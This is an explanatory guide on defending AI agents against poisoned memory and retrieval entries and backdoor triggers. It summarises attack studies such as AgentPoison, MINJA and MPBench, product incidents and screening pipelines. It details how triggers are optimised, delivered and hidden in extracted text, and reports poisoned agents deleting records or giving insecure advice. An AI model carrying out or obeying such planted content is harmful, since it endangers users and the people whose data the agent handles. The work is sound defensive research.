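# Validating Memory and Retrieved Documents in AI Agents Against Planted Backdoor Triggers

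## How planted text and triggers reach an agent's decisions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running a database command, steering a simulated car or paying an invoice. Most agents retrieve text before they act. Some of it comes from agent memory, which is text the agent saved in an earlier session, and the rest comes from a retrieval corpus, a collection of documents the agent searches. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means giving a language model passages retrieved for the current request to draw on in its output.

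An attacker who can place text in an agent's memory or document store can influence the agent without changing the model. A poisoned entry is a memory or document that an attacker has planted or altered. Some poisoned entries take effect on any request about their subject. Others form a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears. The trigger is a word, phrase or condition that the attacker has chosen. Validation covers the checks a builder can run on stored text when the agent saves it, retrieves it or is about to act on it.

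### From request to action

For example, when a user asks an invoice-handling agent to pay a supplier, an encoder, a small neural network, turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The store already holds an embedding for every entry, so the retriever compares the request's embedding with all of them and returns the k most similar entries, where the builder sets k, often to about five. The language model then reads the request and those entries and chooses an action, which the agent carries out by calling a tool.

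Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, write the retrieval step in one line:

R(q, D) = Top-k { sim(E(q), E(d₁)), …, sim(E(q), E(d_N)) }

Here q is the query, D is the store of N entries d₁ to d_N, E is the encoder and sim is a measure of similarity. A common choice for sim is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

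Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the plain request has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the same request with a trigger phrase added has (−0.8, 0.6). The store holds three legitimate entries and two planted ones, and the agent retrieves two entries per request (k = 2).

| Entry | Embedding | Similarity to plain request | Similarity to triggered request |
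|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier payment to this supplier | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| How to approve an invoice | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Office opening hours | (1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Planted entry 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Planted entry 2 | (−0.96, 0.28) | −0.35 | 0.94 |

The retriever returns the earlier payment and the approval procedure for the plain request, but only the two planted entries for the triggered one. The user's task is the same in both cases, yet with the trigger present the model has only the attacker's material to work from. The retrieval rule ranks entries by nearness and does not account for whether they are true or who wrote them.

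An agent's memory often stores past cases, each pairing a request with the solution the agent used. The model treats retrieved cases as examples to imitate. A planted case therefore only has to show the wrong action in a situation that resembles the current one. It doesn't need to argue for that action or tell the model to take it.

### Four attacks with similar symptoms

Any of four attacks could make an agent delete a patient's record for no good reason, and a defense against one can be useless against another.

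The backdoor may be in the model's weights, put there by an attacker who tampered with training or fine-tuning data. Cleaning the memory or the corpus does not remove this kind of backdoor. Tran and colleagues' examples include TrojanRAG, a retriever trained to fetch the attacker's documents when a query contains the trigger, and BALD, a language model fine-tuned to behave unsafely when a retrieved text contains the trigger. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) adds VisualTrap, a backdoor in agents that operate screens, which succeeded more than 90% of the time and survived later fine-tuning on clean data.

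Prompt injection, by contrast, requires no change to the model. The attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. The effect ends with the session unless the agent saves the attacker's text. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), a test of seven models, separately counts runs in which the agent updated its memory or stored skills but did nothing the attacker wanted in that session. A monitor that checks only for misconduct in the current session would not flag any of those runs.

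The other two attacks use poisoned entries in the store. In the first, the entry has no trigger, and the agent can retrieve it on any ordinary request about its subject. *MemoryGraft* (2025) applies this attack to agent memory by planting records of supposedly successful past work. It measures the damage as the share of items retrieved over a set of normal tasks that come from the planted set. In the second, the agent retrieves the entry only when a request contains the trigger, so a builder can run a thousand normal tasks and never see it.

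Tran and colleagues point out that an injected document can serve as false evidence, as context that responds to a trigger, or as a carrier of instructions. A suspicious document's form alone therefore doesn't show which attack it belongs to.

### Poisoning without a trigger

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied attacks without triggers on question answering. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model.

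Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition requires the text to rank among the top k results for the target question, and the generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when it reads that text alone. Their comparison attacks show why meeting one condition is not enough. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, one kind of planted text came up in every search but contained no false claim, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 3% of the questions. Another kind, written to sway the model without regard to retrieval, never came up, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 2%.

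Texts that met both conditions succeeded far more often. With five planted texts per question in a corpus of 2,681,468, a system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 target questions. On two other datasets, with corpora of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the figures were 99% and 91%. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, and manual checks gave similar results.

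A large corpus is evidently no protection, since the retriever returns only the few entries nearest the query. But the experiment's setup also favored the attacker, because the retriever returned five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model often read nothing else. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more poisoned ones than ones with the correct answer.

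In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) reran the attack with a single planted text and newer models, on questions that the system answered correctly without the attack. Against GPT-5.5 it succeeded on 46%, 46% and 30% of questions in the same three sets. The newer model doesn't explain the whole drop from 97%, because the single-text attack also succeeded less often against the older and much smaller Mistral-7B (68%, 73% and 61%) than the five-text attack had against PaLM 2. The results also give builders little reason to count on the next model to resist planted text. GPT-5.2 gave the false answer more often than GPT-4o on all three sets, and a different single-text attack, a variant of the CorruptRAG method from *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, still succeeded between 69% and 91% of the time against GPT-5.5.

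### AgentPoison and the four properties of its trigger

AgentPoison, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), is the standard example of a triggered attack. The attacker can add a few entries to the agent's memory or corpus and has full access to the encoder that produces the embeddings, but does not train any model. Each planted entry combines a normal request containing the trigger with a solution that leads towards the attacker's chosen action. The attacker wants the agent to take that action whenever the trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise.

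Attackers have full access to many encoders because those encoders are public. Chen and colleagues also found that triggers chosen against one encoder mostly carried over to others, including an OpenAI encoder that outsiders can reach only through its API. Keeping the choice of encoder secret is therefore a weak defence.

The attacker selects the trigger for four properties, and each of them undermines a different check.

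Requests that contain the trigger lie far from normal requests in embedding space, as in the small table above. This distance keeps the planted entries out of normal results, so a builder who tests the agent on ordinary tasks or watches for a drop in accuracy won't notice them. Much of the attack's success also depends on this distance. When Chen and colleagues dropped this property, the share of triggered questions for which the question-answering agent retrieved only planted entries fell from 65.5% to 25.5%.

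Triggered requests also lie close to one another, whatever else the user has asked for, so a handful of planted entries can serve every triggered request and fill all k places. Without this closeness, the same retrieval figure fell to 38.6%. Filling every place undermines any check that compares the retrieved entries with each other and trusts the majority, because the planted entries are then the majority. Chen and colleagues make this argument against an earlier defence that has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers.

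The trigger should also push the model towards the target action once the planted examples are in its context. To do this, it must overcome the model's own judgement and any filter inside the agent that picks the most useful of the retrieved cases. The evidence that this property helps is mixed, and it seems to matter less than getting the planted examples retrieved. Dropping it cut the attack's final success rate on the question-answering agent from 58.6% to 45.9%, made almost no difference on the driving agent, and raised the rate on the health-records agent from 58.3% to 83.6%.

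Finally, the trigger reads naturally in its sentence, so human readers are less likely to notice it. The natural wording also makes perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model rates as improbable, less effective.

Planted entries can look ordinary. For the driving agent, Chen and colleagues took real recorded cases in which stopping the car was the right decision, added only the trigger, and planted them. The model learns to connect the trigger with stopping, but someone checking the entries for false or dangerous advice would find none.

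### What AgentPoison achieved

Chen and colleagues attacked three agents. The first, Agent-Driver, plans the path of a self-driving car, and the attacker tried to make the car stop suddenly. The second answers multi-step reasoning questions from the StrategyQA dataset. It uses the ReAct method, which alternates reasoning with look-ups, and the attacker tried to make it give wrong or useless answers. The third, EHRAgent, works on electronic health records, and the attacker tried to make it delete a patient's data. EHRAgent normally starts with only four stored cases. Almost every attack succeeded against a store that small, so Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 700 cases to make the test harder.

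They ran each agent with two language models and two types of retriever. The success rates below are averages over those four combinations, calculated from their published results.

| Agent | Entries in store | Planted entries | Retrieval success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | about 23,000 | 20 (0.09%) | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | about 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | 63.8% | 68.5% |
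| Health records | 700 | 2 (0.29%) | 98.4% | 61.6% |

Retrieval success is the share of triggered test requests for which every retrieved entry is a planted one, so a single legitimate entry makes the attempt a failure. Chen and colleagues report an average of 81.2%. When retrieval succeeded, the agent chose the target action on an average of 59.4% of requests. End-to-end success, the share of triggered requests that ended in the real effect the attacker wanted, such as a car well off its safe path or a deletion command, averaged 62.6%. Benign accuracy, the share of requests without the trigger that the agent handles correctly, fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points.

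In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim an average attack success rate above 80% on each agent. Only the retrieval figure matches that claim, and the question-answering agent fell well short of 80% even on retrieval. None of the twelve combinations of agent, model and retriever exceeded 72.5% end to end. For a builder estimating how often the harm occurs, 62.6% is the relevant figure. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports the retrieval and end-to-end rates separately, which is better practice. The abstract's claim that the attacker poisons less than 0.1% of the store is also wrong for the health-records agent, where two entries in 700 come to almost 0.3%.

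Even the 62.6% needs some care, because any wrong or unhelpful answer from the question-answering agent counted as a success for the attacker. With LLaMA 3 as its model, that agent got only about half of its questions right without an attack, so a good part of its 72% "success" was probably ordinary error. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) avoids this problem by running every task twice, once with an empty memory and once with forged content. It counts a success only if the first run was safe and the second took the attacker's action. It also does not compare its rates with those of AgentPoison and MemoryGraft, because the attacks have different targets, threat models and definitions of success. That caution seems right, and it applies to most rankings of attacks.

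The 0.74 loss in benign accuracy is an average over uneven results. Accuracy fell by 4 points in one combination and rose by more than 3 in others. The published results give 0.74 if every rise is counted as zero. They still support the general finding that a drop in benign accuracy would be a poor way to detect this attack.

Chen and colleagues also report retrieval success with only one planted entry or a trigger of only one token (a word or part of a word). Success averaged 62.0% with one entry and a four-token trigger, and 79.0% with 32 entries and a one-token trigger.

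### What later tests found

These experiments used the language models GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3, both long superseded by late 2026. The stores have also changed, which matters at least as much. AgentPoison assumes that the store keeps the attacker's text word for word, but in many current memory systems a language model picks out the facts worth keeping from a conversation and rewrites them before storage.

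Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested how extracting and rewriting memories affects the attack. They adapted AgentPoison so that the attacker could only talk to the agent, and planted one entry among 2,000 in each of three agents, for personal, medical and financial questions. They counted the attack as successful when the agent's final answer to a triggered question followed the planted content. On a plain RAG store that keeps text verbatim, AgentPoison succeeded on 72%, 51% and 43% of triggered questions. On Mem0 and LangMem, two widely used memory systems that extract and rewrite text, it succeeded on 0% to 2%. On a third system, A-Mem, it succeeded on 6% to 31%.

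Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to three causes. The extraction step may drop the trigger as noise because it is unrelated to the rest of the text. It may store the trigger and the harmful content as two separate facts, so that a triggered request retrieves only the harmless one. Or it may reword the trigger, so that the stored version no longer matches the trigger in a later request.

The same paper gives a strong reason not to treat memory extraction as a defence in its own right. Wang and colleagues designed a new attack, MemPoison, with the extraction step in mind, and it succeeded on 77% to 95% of triggered questions across the three memory systems. In a further comparison of seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, its success rate ranged from 82% to 95%. The earlier low figures establish only that extraction stopped an attack not designed for it, and that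 success rates depend on the memory store as much as on the model. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that follows a single poisoned observation through five memory systems, accordingly treats each system as a whole, including how it retrieves entries and how much it lets the model read.

### How a trigger gets into a request

A planted entry with a trigger does nothing until a request contains that trigger. In the AgentPoison experiments, the researchers added the trigger to requests themselves. Outside a laboratory, the trigger can get into a request in three ways.

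The attacker may be the user, since an agent often has permissions that its user lacks. Tran and colleagues describe the general pattern, known as the confused deputy, in which someone without the right to do something gets a more privileged system to do it for them. The risk is clearest when a whole team shares an agent. One member, or someone using a stolen account, can plant the entry and later send the request that activates it.

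A user can also supply the trigger unknowingly. *AIP* (2025) studies one version, in which the attacker circulates a ready-made instructional prompt containing a rare but natural-sounding phrase, and anyone who pastes the prompt into a request supplies the trigger. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also put the trigger in a web page, an email or a shared document, so that it enters the exchange when the user asks the agent to summarise that content. A filter that examines only what the user typed would miss a trigger delivered this way.

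The trigger phrase may also occur by chance in a user's question. *Phantom* (2024) uses everyday words as triggers, such as the name of a sport or a large entertainment company, so anyone who asks about that subject sets off the attack. In tests on two question sets with Vicuna-7B, a small model, the attack made the model refuse to answer 93% to 96% of the time and give a biased opinion 63% to 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the victims' habits can tailor the trigger to phrases they are likely to use.

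AgentPoison's triggers are designed to lie far from everyday requests in embedding space, so they will seldom turn up in those requests by chance. Attackers will probably have to deliver such a trigger themselves or hide it in something the victim's agent reads. An attacker who uses an everyday word as the trigger avoids this work, but anyone who tests the agent on the right subject can then find the backdoor by accident.

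## Listing every route by which text enters memory or the corpus

A trigger works only if the attacker's entry is already in the agent's memory or corpus. In the AgentPoison experiments, the researchers put the entries there themselves. A real attacker needs a route in, and most agents have several, because they save text from emails, web pages and files that strangers can write. Validation starts with a list of these routes, because builders can only add checks to the routes they know about.

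### An inventory for a booking assistant

The inventory records who can write to each store, through which channel, who reads it and which actions its entries can influence. A store with several channels needs a row for each, because different people can use them. The table below covers a hypothetical assistant that reads its user's email, browses the web and books travel. The user works at a company whose staff share a folder of travel policies.

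| Store | Who can write | Channel | Who reads it | Actions it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The user, and any website whose ready-made prompt the user clicks | Chat | The assistant, in all the user's later sessions | Which suppliers it recommends and books |
| Long-term memory | Anyone who knows the user's email address | Inbox checks, including scheduled ones | As above | Bookings, payments, calendar invitations |
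| Long-term memory | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment on one | Web browsing | As above | Which booking site or helpline it uses |
| Session summaries | Every source the assistant read in that session | Summarising when the context fills | As above | Any later action |
| Saved procedures | Any source that affected a finished booking | The assistant's write-up of the task | The assistant and its helper agents | Every step of similar bookings |
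| Travel-policy corpus | Staff with edit rights, and authors of files they upload | Text extraction and indexing | Every employee's assistant | Spending limits, approved suppliers |
| Memory files on disk | Any program running under the user's account | Direct file access | The assistant, in all later sessions | Any later action |

Email is probably the route open to the most attackers, because anyone who knows a user's address can send text to the agent (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*). Personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, check the inbox on a schedule and notify the user only under preset conditions, so the agent may read an attacker's message when nobody is watching.

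The last column should list everything the agent can do in a session that reads the store, whatever the entries seem to be about. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack in which a user gives the agent an outside source to answer a harmless question unrelated to calendars, and the source leaves a rule in memory. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent adds the attacker's account to the guest list.

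If several agents read a store, its row should also list each of them and the actions they can take. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler warns that a poisoned entry can pass from one user's chat to another's, or to a helper agent working in the background.

### Four channels into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which an agent writes to its long-term memory. It distinguishes them by what causes the write and what determines the stored content.

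An agent may save text to memory because of an explicit instruction or a standing save policy. An explicit instruction should come from the user, but the model may also obey one it finds in a web page. For a standing save policy, the builder uses the system prompt (permanent instructions to the model) to tell the agent to keep whatever seems relevant, and the model judges each piece of incoming text against that policy.

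When a session ends or the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) fills up, the model summarises the session so far and stores the result. Dash and colleagues call this compaction. Finally, an agent may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill, which it follows when a similar task comes up. A poisoned procedure is more dangerous than a poisoned fact because it sets the agent's steps directly.

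An explicit instruction lets the attacker choose the words that are stored. The other three channels depend on the model's judgement of what to store, so the attacker has to supply text that looks worth keeping.

Dash and colleagues define six classes of attack on these channels. Three are strong-signal attacks, meaning that the raw text contains a pattern a classifier could pick out:

- An explicit command tells the agent to remember something.
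- A conditional command tells the agent to save something once the user says a common word such as "yes". The condition resembles a trigger, but it controls when the agent stores the entry and has no bearing on when the entry takes effect.
- Repetition states the same claim several times, often in different words, so that the model treats it as important when it summarises.

Weak-signal attacks have no such pattern and read like legitimate content:

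- A plausible fact might be a line in a network guide that calls it standard practice to re-enter passwords at an outside address.
- A false precedent is a made-up record of a successful past task with a harmful step in it.
- A poisoned procedure starts as a real task into which the attacker has slipped a step, and the agent then saves the whole sequence as a skill.

The next table matches these attacks to the nine weaknesses that Dash and colleagues find in models, prompts and system design.

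| Weakness | Channels it exposes | Attacks that exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Model cannot separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction | Explicit and conditional commands |
| Model loses track of which source supplied what | Save policy, summarisation | Repetition, plausible fact, false precedent |
| Save policy is vague | Save policy | Plausible fact, false precedent |
| Summarising prompt ignores sources | Summarisation | Repetition |
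| No check between the decision to save and storage | All except procedures | Both commands, plausible fact, false precedent |
| All sources share one context | All except procedures | Explicit and conditional commands |
| Long outside text can bring on summarisation | Summarisation | Repetition |
| No check on new procedures | Procedures | Poisoned procedure |
| Agent refines procedures by building on earlier versions | Procedures | Poisoned procedure |

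The last weakness makes delay harmful because an agent that improves its own skills treats any step that ran without an error as proven, so later versions can come to depend on the attacker's step.

### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases across seven kinds of task, including email, web browsing and calendars. They ran it on OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES agent, both using the language model GPT-OSS-120B.

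Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent handles a normal task that involves the attacker's text. A second language model then inspects the memory and decides whether it now holds the attacker's directive. The attack success rate (ASR) in MPBench is the share of cases in which it does, so the figure measures storage and says nothing yet about harm. In the second session, the user makes a related request. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of successful writes after which the agent's response follows the stored directive. Failed writes do not enter into it:

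ASR = successful writes / all cases

RSR = writes that changed the later response / successful writes

ASR averages 50.46% and RSR 41.05% across two agents with very different rates. The "both" columns show the product of the two rates, which is the share of all cases in which the text was stored and also changed later behaviour.

| Attack | OpenClaw ASR | OpenClaw RSR | OpenClaw both | HERMES ASR | HERMES RSR | HERMES both |
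|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repetition | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
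| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

OpenClaw has no channel for turning tasks into procedures, so the last attack does not apply to it.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. HERMES has a looser save policy and summarises after only 2,200 characters, so it stores more of the attacker's text. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when it calls a search tool. An inventory should therefore note whether the agent loads each store automatically or only when it searches.

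They conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison". It is plausible that such agents are easier to poison, but a comparison of two agents that differ in many ways cannot show that the risk rises in proportion. Signal strength also predicts success less reliably than the categories suggest. On OpenClaw, the false precedent, a weak-signal attack, got into memory more often than the explicit command.

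The test also simplified delivery for email, Slack and web tasks by giving the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted outside data, so the agent didn't have to fetch it. A deployed agent might not get such a label, and the success rates could differ.

OpenClaw is probably more vulnerable than its 5% on MPBench suggests. Zhang and colleagues attacked the same agent, running GPT-5.4, with emails written by a language model they had trained for the purpose. A single email succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored a false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply, and was affected by the memory in a later session. The rate was 71.4% for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison with MPBench is rough because the models differ, but MPBench's attacks came from fixed templates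 that nobody had tuned against a working agent, so its figures look like lower bounds.

### How prompt-injection defences did

MPBench also tested four existing defences against prompt injection, all of which look for malicious instructions in incoming text. Dash and colleagues first ran them as published, without retraining.

| Defence | Attacks flagged | Harmless items flagged | Strong-signal attacks flagged | Weak-signal attacks flagged |
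|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

PromptArmor, the best of the four, uses a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 86 million for PIGuard's, but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than attacks.

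Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning. They report no meaningful improvement, which slightly understates the results. PIGuard detected 46.7% of weak-signal attacks, up from 18.3%, though its false positive rate also rose, from 0.3% to 5.3%. CommandSans caught more attacks, and its false positive rate fell from 45.0% to 8.7%. PromptArmor got slightly worse.

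They also describe weak-signal attacks as indistinguishable in meaning from legitimate content, but this can't be strictly true, because PromptArmor flagged 42.5% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. The attacks are still hard to detect in practice. No version of any defence caught even half of them, and filters designed for stored text need to do better.

### When the attacker is an ordinary user

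Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can act as users, and stores that several users share. But many agents share memory across users, because a larger set of past cases helps everyone. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that a user of such an agent can carry out with questions alone.

Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks routine questions about A and adds a false claim that A's data is now under B's number. The agent includes this claim in its reasoning and saves the question and reasoning as a past case. The attacker gradually removes the added text from later questions, but the agent keeps substituting B for A because it imitates its saved cases.

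The agent itself writes a record to the store, in its usual format, that pairs an ordinary question with reasoning that looks up the wrong patient. The trigger is patient A's number, which a doctor later supplies when asking about A in the course of routine work.

Dong and colleagues tested health-records, shopping and question-answering agents that ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They measured injection success as the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the attacker's reasoning, which averaged 98.2%. The attack success rate was the share of later questions about the victim for which the response contained the malicious reasoning, whether or not any harm followed. It averaged 76.8%, ranging from 57.0% on one set of health records to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

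The conditions favored the attacker. All users shared one memory, which started with four records for the health-records agent and none for the others. Most tests used 15 attack questions and 50 ordinary ones, so the attacker asked nearly a quarter of all questions, and more if the shortened repeats are counted separately. AgentPoison needed a far smaller share of the store.

The attack sometimes succeeded less often when there were more ordinary questions. On the MIMIC-III health records, its success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100. But on the eICU health records it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it barely changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar, which makes it harder for the malicious records to rank highest. All of these memory stores are far smaller than a busy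 hospital's would be, so the success rates for a mature system remain uncertain.

Giving each user a separate memory would stop the basic attack. An attacker could still hijack an account, as Dong and colleagues point out, but would then reach only that account's memory. User approval is a weaker safeguard in a shared store. The shopping agent saved only sessions that its user could confirm had gone well, and in this attack that user is the attacker.

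### Documents and text that people cannot see

A program usually builds the retrieval corpus by collecting files from a wiki, a shared drive or the web, extracting their text, splitting it into passages and adding them to the search index. No model has to decide that a document is worth keeping, so anyone who can edit a source can write to the corpus, often long after a colleague approved the first version. The inventory should name everyone with edit rights, since a folder's listed owner may be only one of them.

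Human review can miss planted text because the reviewer and the model may read different text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a compliance report in an Office format. A passage formatted as hidden falsely claims a security certification, and a drawing's description falsely claims that a vendor has approval. Neither appears in the default view, but two common extraction tools pass the hidden passage to the model as ordinary report text.

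Extraction can also lose text. The same paper finds that tools reading only a document's main body drop its headers, footnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions. A reviewer might approve a policy because a footnote limits it, while the model receives the policy without the footnote. An attacker can exploit this without writing anything false, and the model's answer won't show that text is missing.

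Other formats have the same problem. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies PDFs whose extracted text differs from the visible page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) surveys related tricks, including comments in a web page's code that are not shown on screen and altered fonts that display one character while the extractor reads another. The test system in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) has optional settings for stripping hidden elements and invisible characters from web text. Builders should check whether the equivalent settings are switched on in their own systems.

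The channel column should therefore include the extraction tool and its version, because an update may change what the model receives. Anyone who approves documents for the corpus should see the extracted text next to the normal view.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented product case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers at Cisco gave it the routine task of setting up a software project. Claude Code offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. One package ran a script during installation, which npm normally allows. The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine and changed settings so that attacker-controlled text would accompany every prompt.

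This route falls outside Dash and colleagues' four channels. The model did not save the text itself, so no save policy or filter on the agent's own writes would have checked it. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, which gave those lines great authority. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret access key, it recommended putting the key directly in the shared source code and gave no warning.

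Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, calls the flaw MemoryTrap and approves of the fix, but its author belongs to the Cisco team, so the approval is not independent. The fix gives poisoned memories less authority but leaves the route open. Anthropic told Cisco that it deliberately lets scripts running as the user change memories, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Builders who rely on that boundary need a row in the inventory for every program with access to the memory files.

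Forcepoint offers much weaker evidence. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a post for the security company, Faizan describes a travel assistant that reads a web page with hidden text naming a fake emergency booking service. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake service. The accompanying program, which Faizan calls a concept, simulates the attack with simple pattern matching instead of a language model. It makes the sequence easy to follow but doesn't show how often a real assistant would be fooled.

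Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional memories (Microsoft, 2026). The prompts came from 31 real companies. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt containing instructions to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

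The prompt arrives through the user's own chat, so a system that trusts whatever the user types will trust the prompt too. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may trust comments that strangers post there. Microsoft counted attempts and gives no figure for how many assistants stored the text, but it reports that success varied between products and over time.

Microsoft found no hackers or scammers behind these prompts, but this is weak evidence against criminal use because it counted only one route and few users ever inspect what their agent has stored. Attacks are also harder to notice when they are delayed. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, explains that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who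 is at risk?*). The booking assistant's inbox, the open web and the shared policy folder deserve attention first because many people can write to each of them.

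## Screening text before it is stored

A write-time check examines text after the agent decides to save it and before the store accepts it. Dash and colleagues list the lack of such a check among the weaknesses that let poisoned entries into memory. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups write-time defences by what they examine. Some scan the content, some record its provenance (where it came from and how it has changed) and admit only verified entries, and some score each entry for how unusual it looks. Content scanning needs only the text, which makes it easy to add to an existing agent but limits what it can catch.

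### The steps in order

A screening pipeline runs its cheap steps first and saves the expensive one, a call to a language model, for doubtful items.

| Step | What goes in | What it catches | What happens to a flagged item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The page, file or email as it arrived | Text that a human reader would not see | The program drops the hidden text and logs it |
| Normalisation | The visible text | Invisible characters, look-alike letters, encoded passages | The program converts them to plain text, or holds the item if it cannot |
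| Length and structure | The plain text and its metadata | Oversized or malformed entries | The store rejects the entry |
| Secrets | The same | Passwords, access keys, card numbers | The store rejects the entry or removes the secret |
| Instruction patterns | The same | Phrases that override instructions, give the model a new role or send data elsewhere | The store rejects clear matches and passes doubtful ones to the model |
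| Model judge | Doubtful items, with a label for their source | Malicious instructions in unfamiliar wording | The store rejects the entry, quarantines it or saves it with a warning flag |

Extraction would stop the attack in Faizan's travel example, which relies on hidden text. But dropping all hidden text also removes useful content from legitimate pages, such as labels for screen readers and menus that open on a click. An attacker can also avoid removal by putting the same claim in visible text.

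Text has to be normalised before pattern matching because one invisible character inside a word can defeat a simple pattern. Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, defines a conversion called NFKC that turns variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. It does not remove zero-width spaces or change a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin letter it resembles, so a builder needs separate rules for both. Those rules need exceptions, because Persian spelling uses a zero-width character and a Russian customer's name is properly Cyrillic. The agent should also store the normalised version. If it stores the original, the model will read text that the steps after normalisation did not examine.

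The remaining four steps match the stages of Aegis, an open-source memory system described and tested in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026). The first stage limits the length of an entry and the size and depth of its metadata, and checks the encoding. The second looks for personal data and for strings shaped like passwords or access keys. It tests possible card numbers with the Luhn checksum, a calculation on the digits that checks whether a card number is valid in form. This stage is meant to keep secrets out of storage, where a later session could leak them. The third uses fixed rules to detect malicious instructions.

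These three stages take tens of microseconds per item, so they can run on every write. The trained detectors in Karunanidhi's comparison take about 200 milliseconds. Aegis calls a language model only if the text comes from an untrusted or unknown source, if other agents will be able to read the entry, or if the rules have flagged the text without rejecting it. Aegis rejects the text if the model's confidence that it is malicious is at least 0.8. If the confidence is between a lower threshold and 0.8, Aegis adds a flag but does not change its decision. The flag protects the agent only if a later check reads it, so quarantine is safer for doubtful entries about payments or credentials.

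### How ten configurations performed

Karunanidhi ran ten configurations on five collections of text, two of which contain attacks. One, from the software company deepset, has 662 items, including 263 direct injections, which are commands to the model in the user's own input. The other is a sample of 250 indirect injections from InjecAgent, a benchmark of commands hidden in material that an agent reads.

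The other three collections contain harmless text. One has 750 ordinary requests and passages from Dolly-15k, and another has 750 realistic memory entries generated by a program. The third has 339 sentences from NotInject with words that injection detectors tend to react to, such as those a person might use when discussing security.

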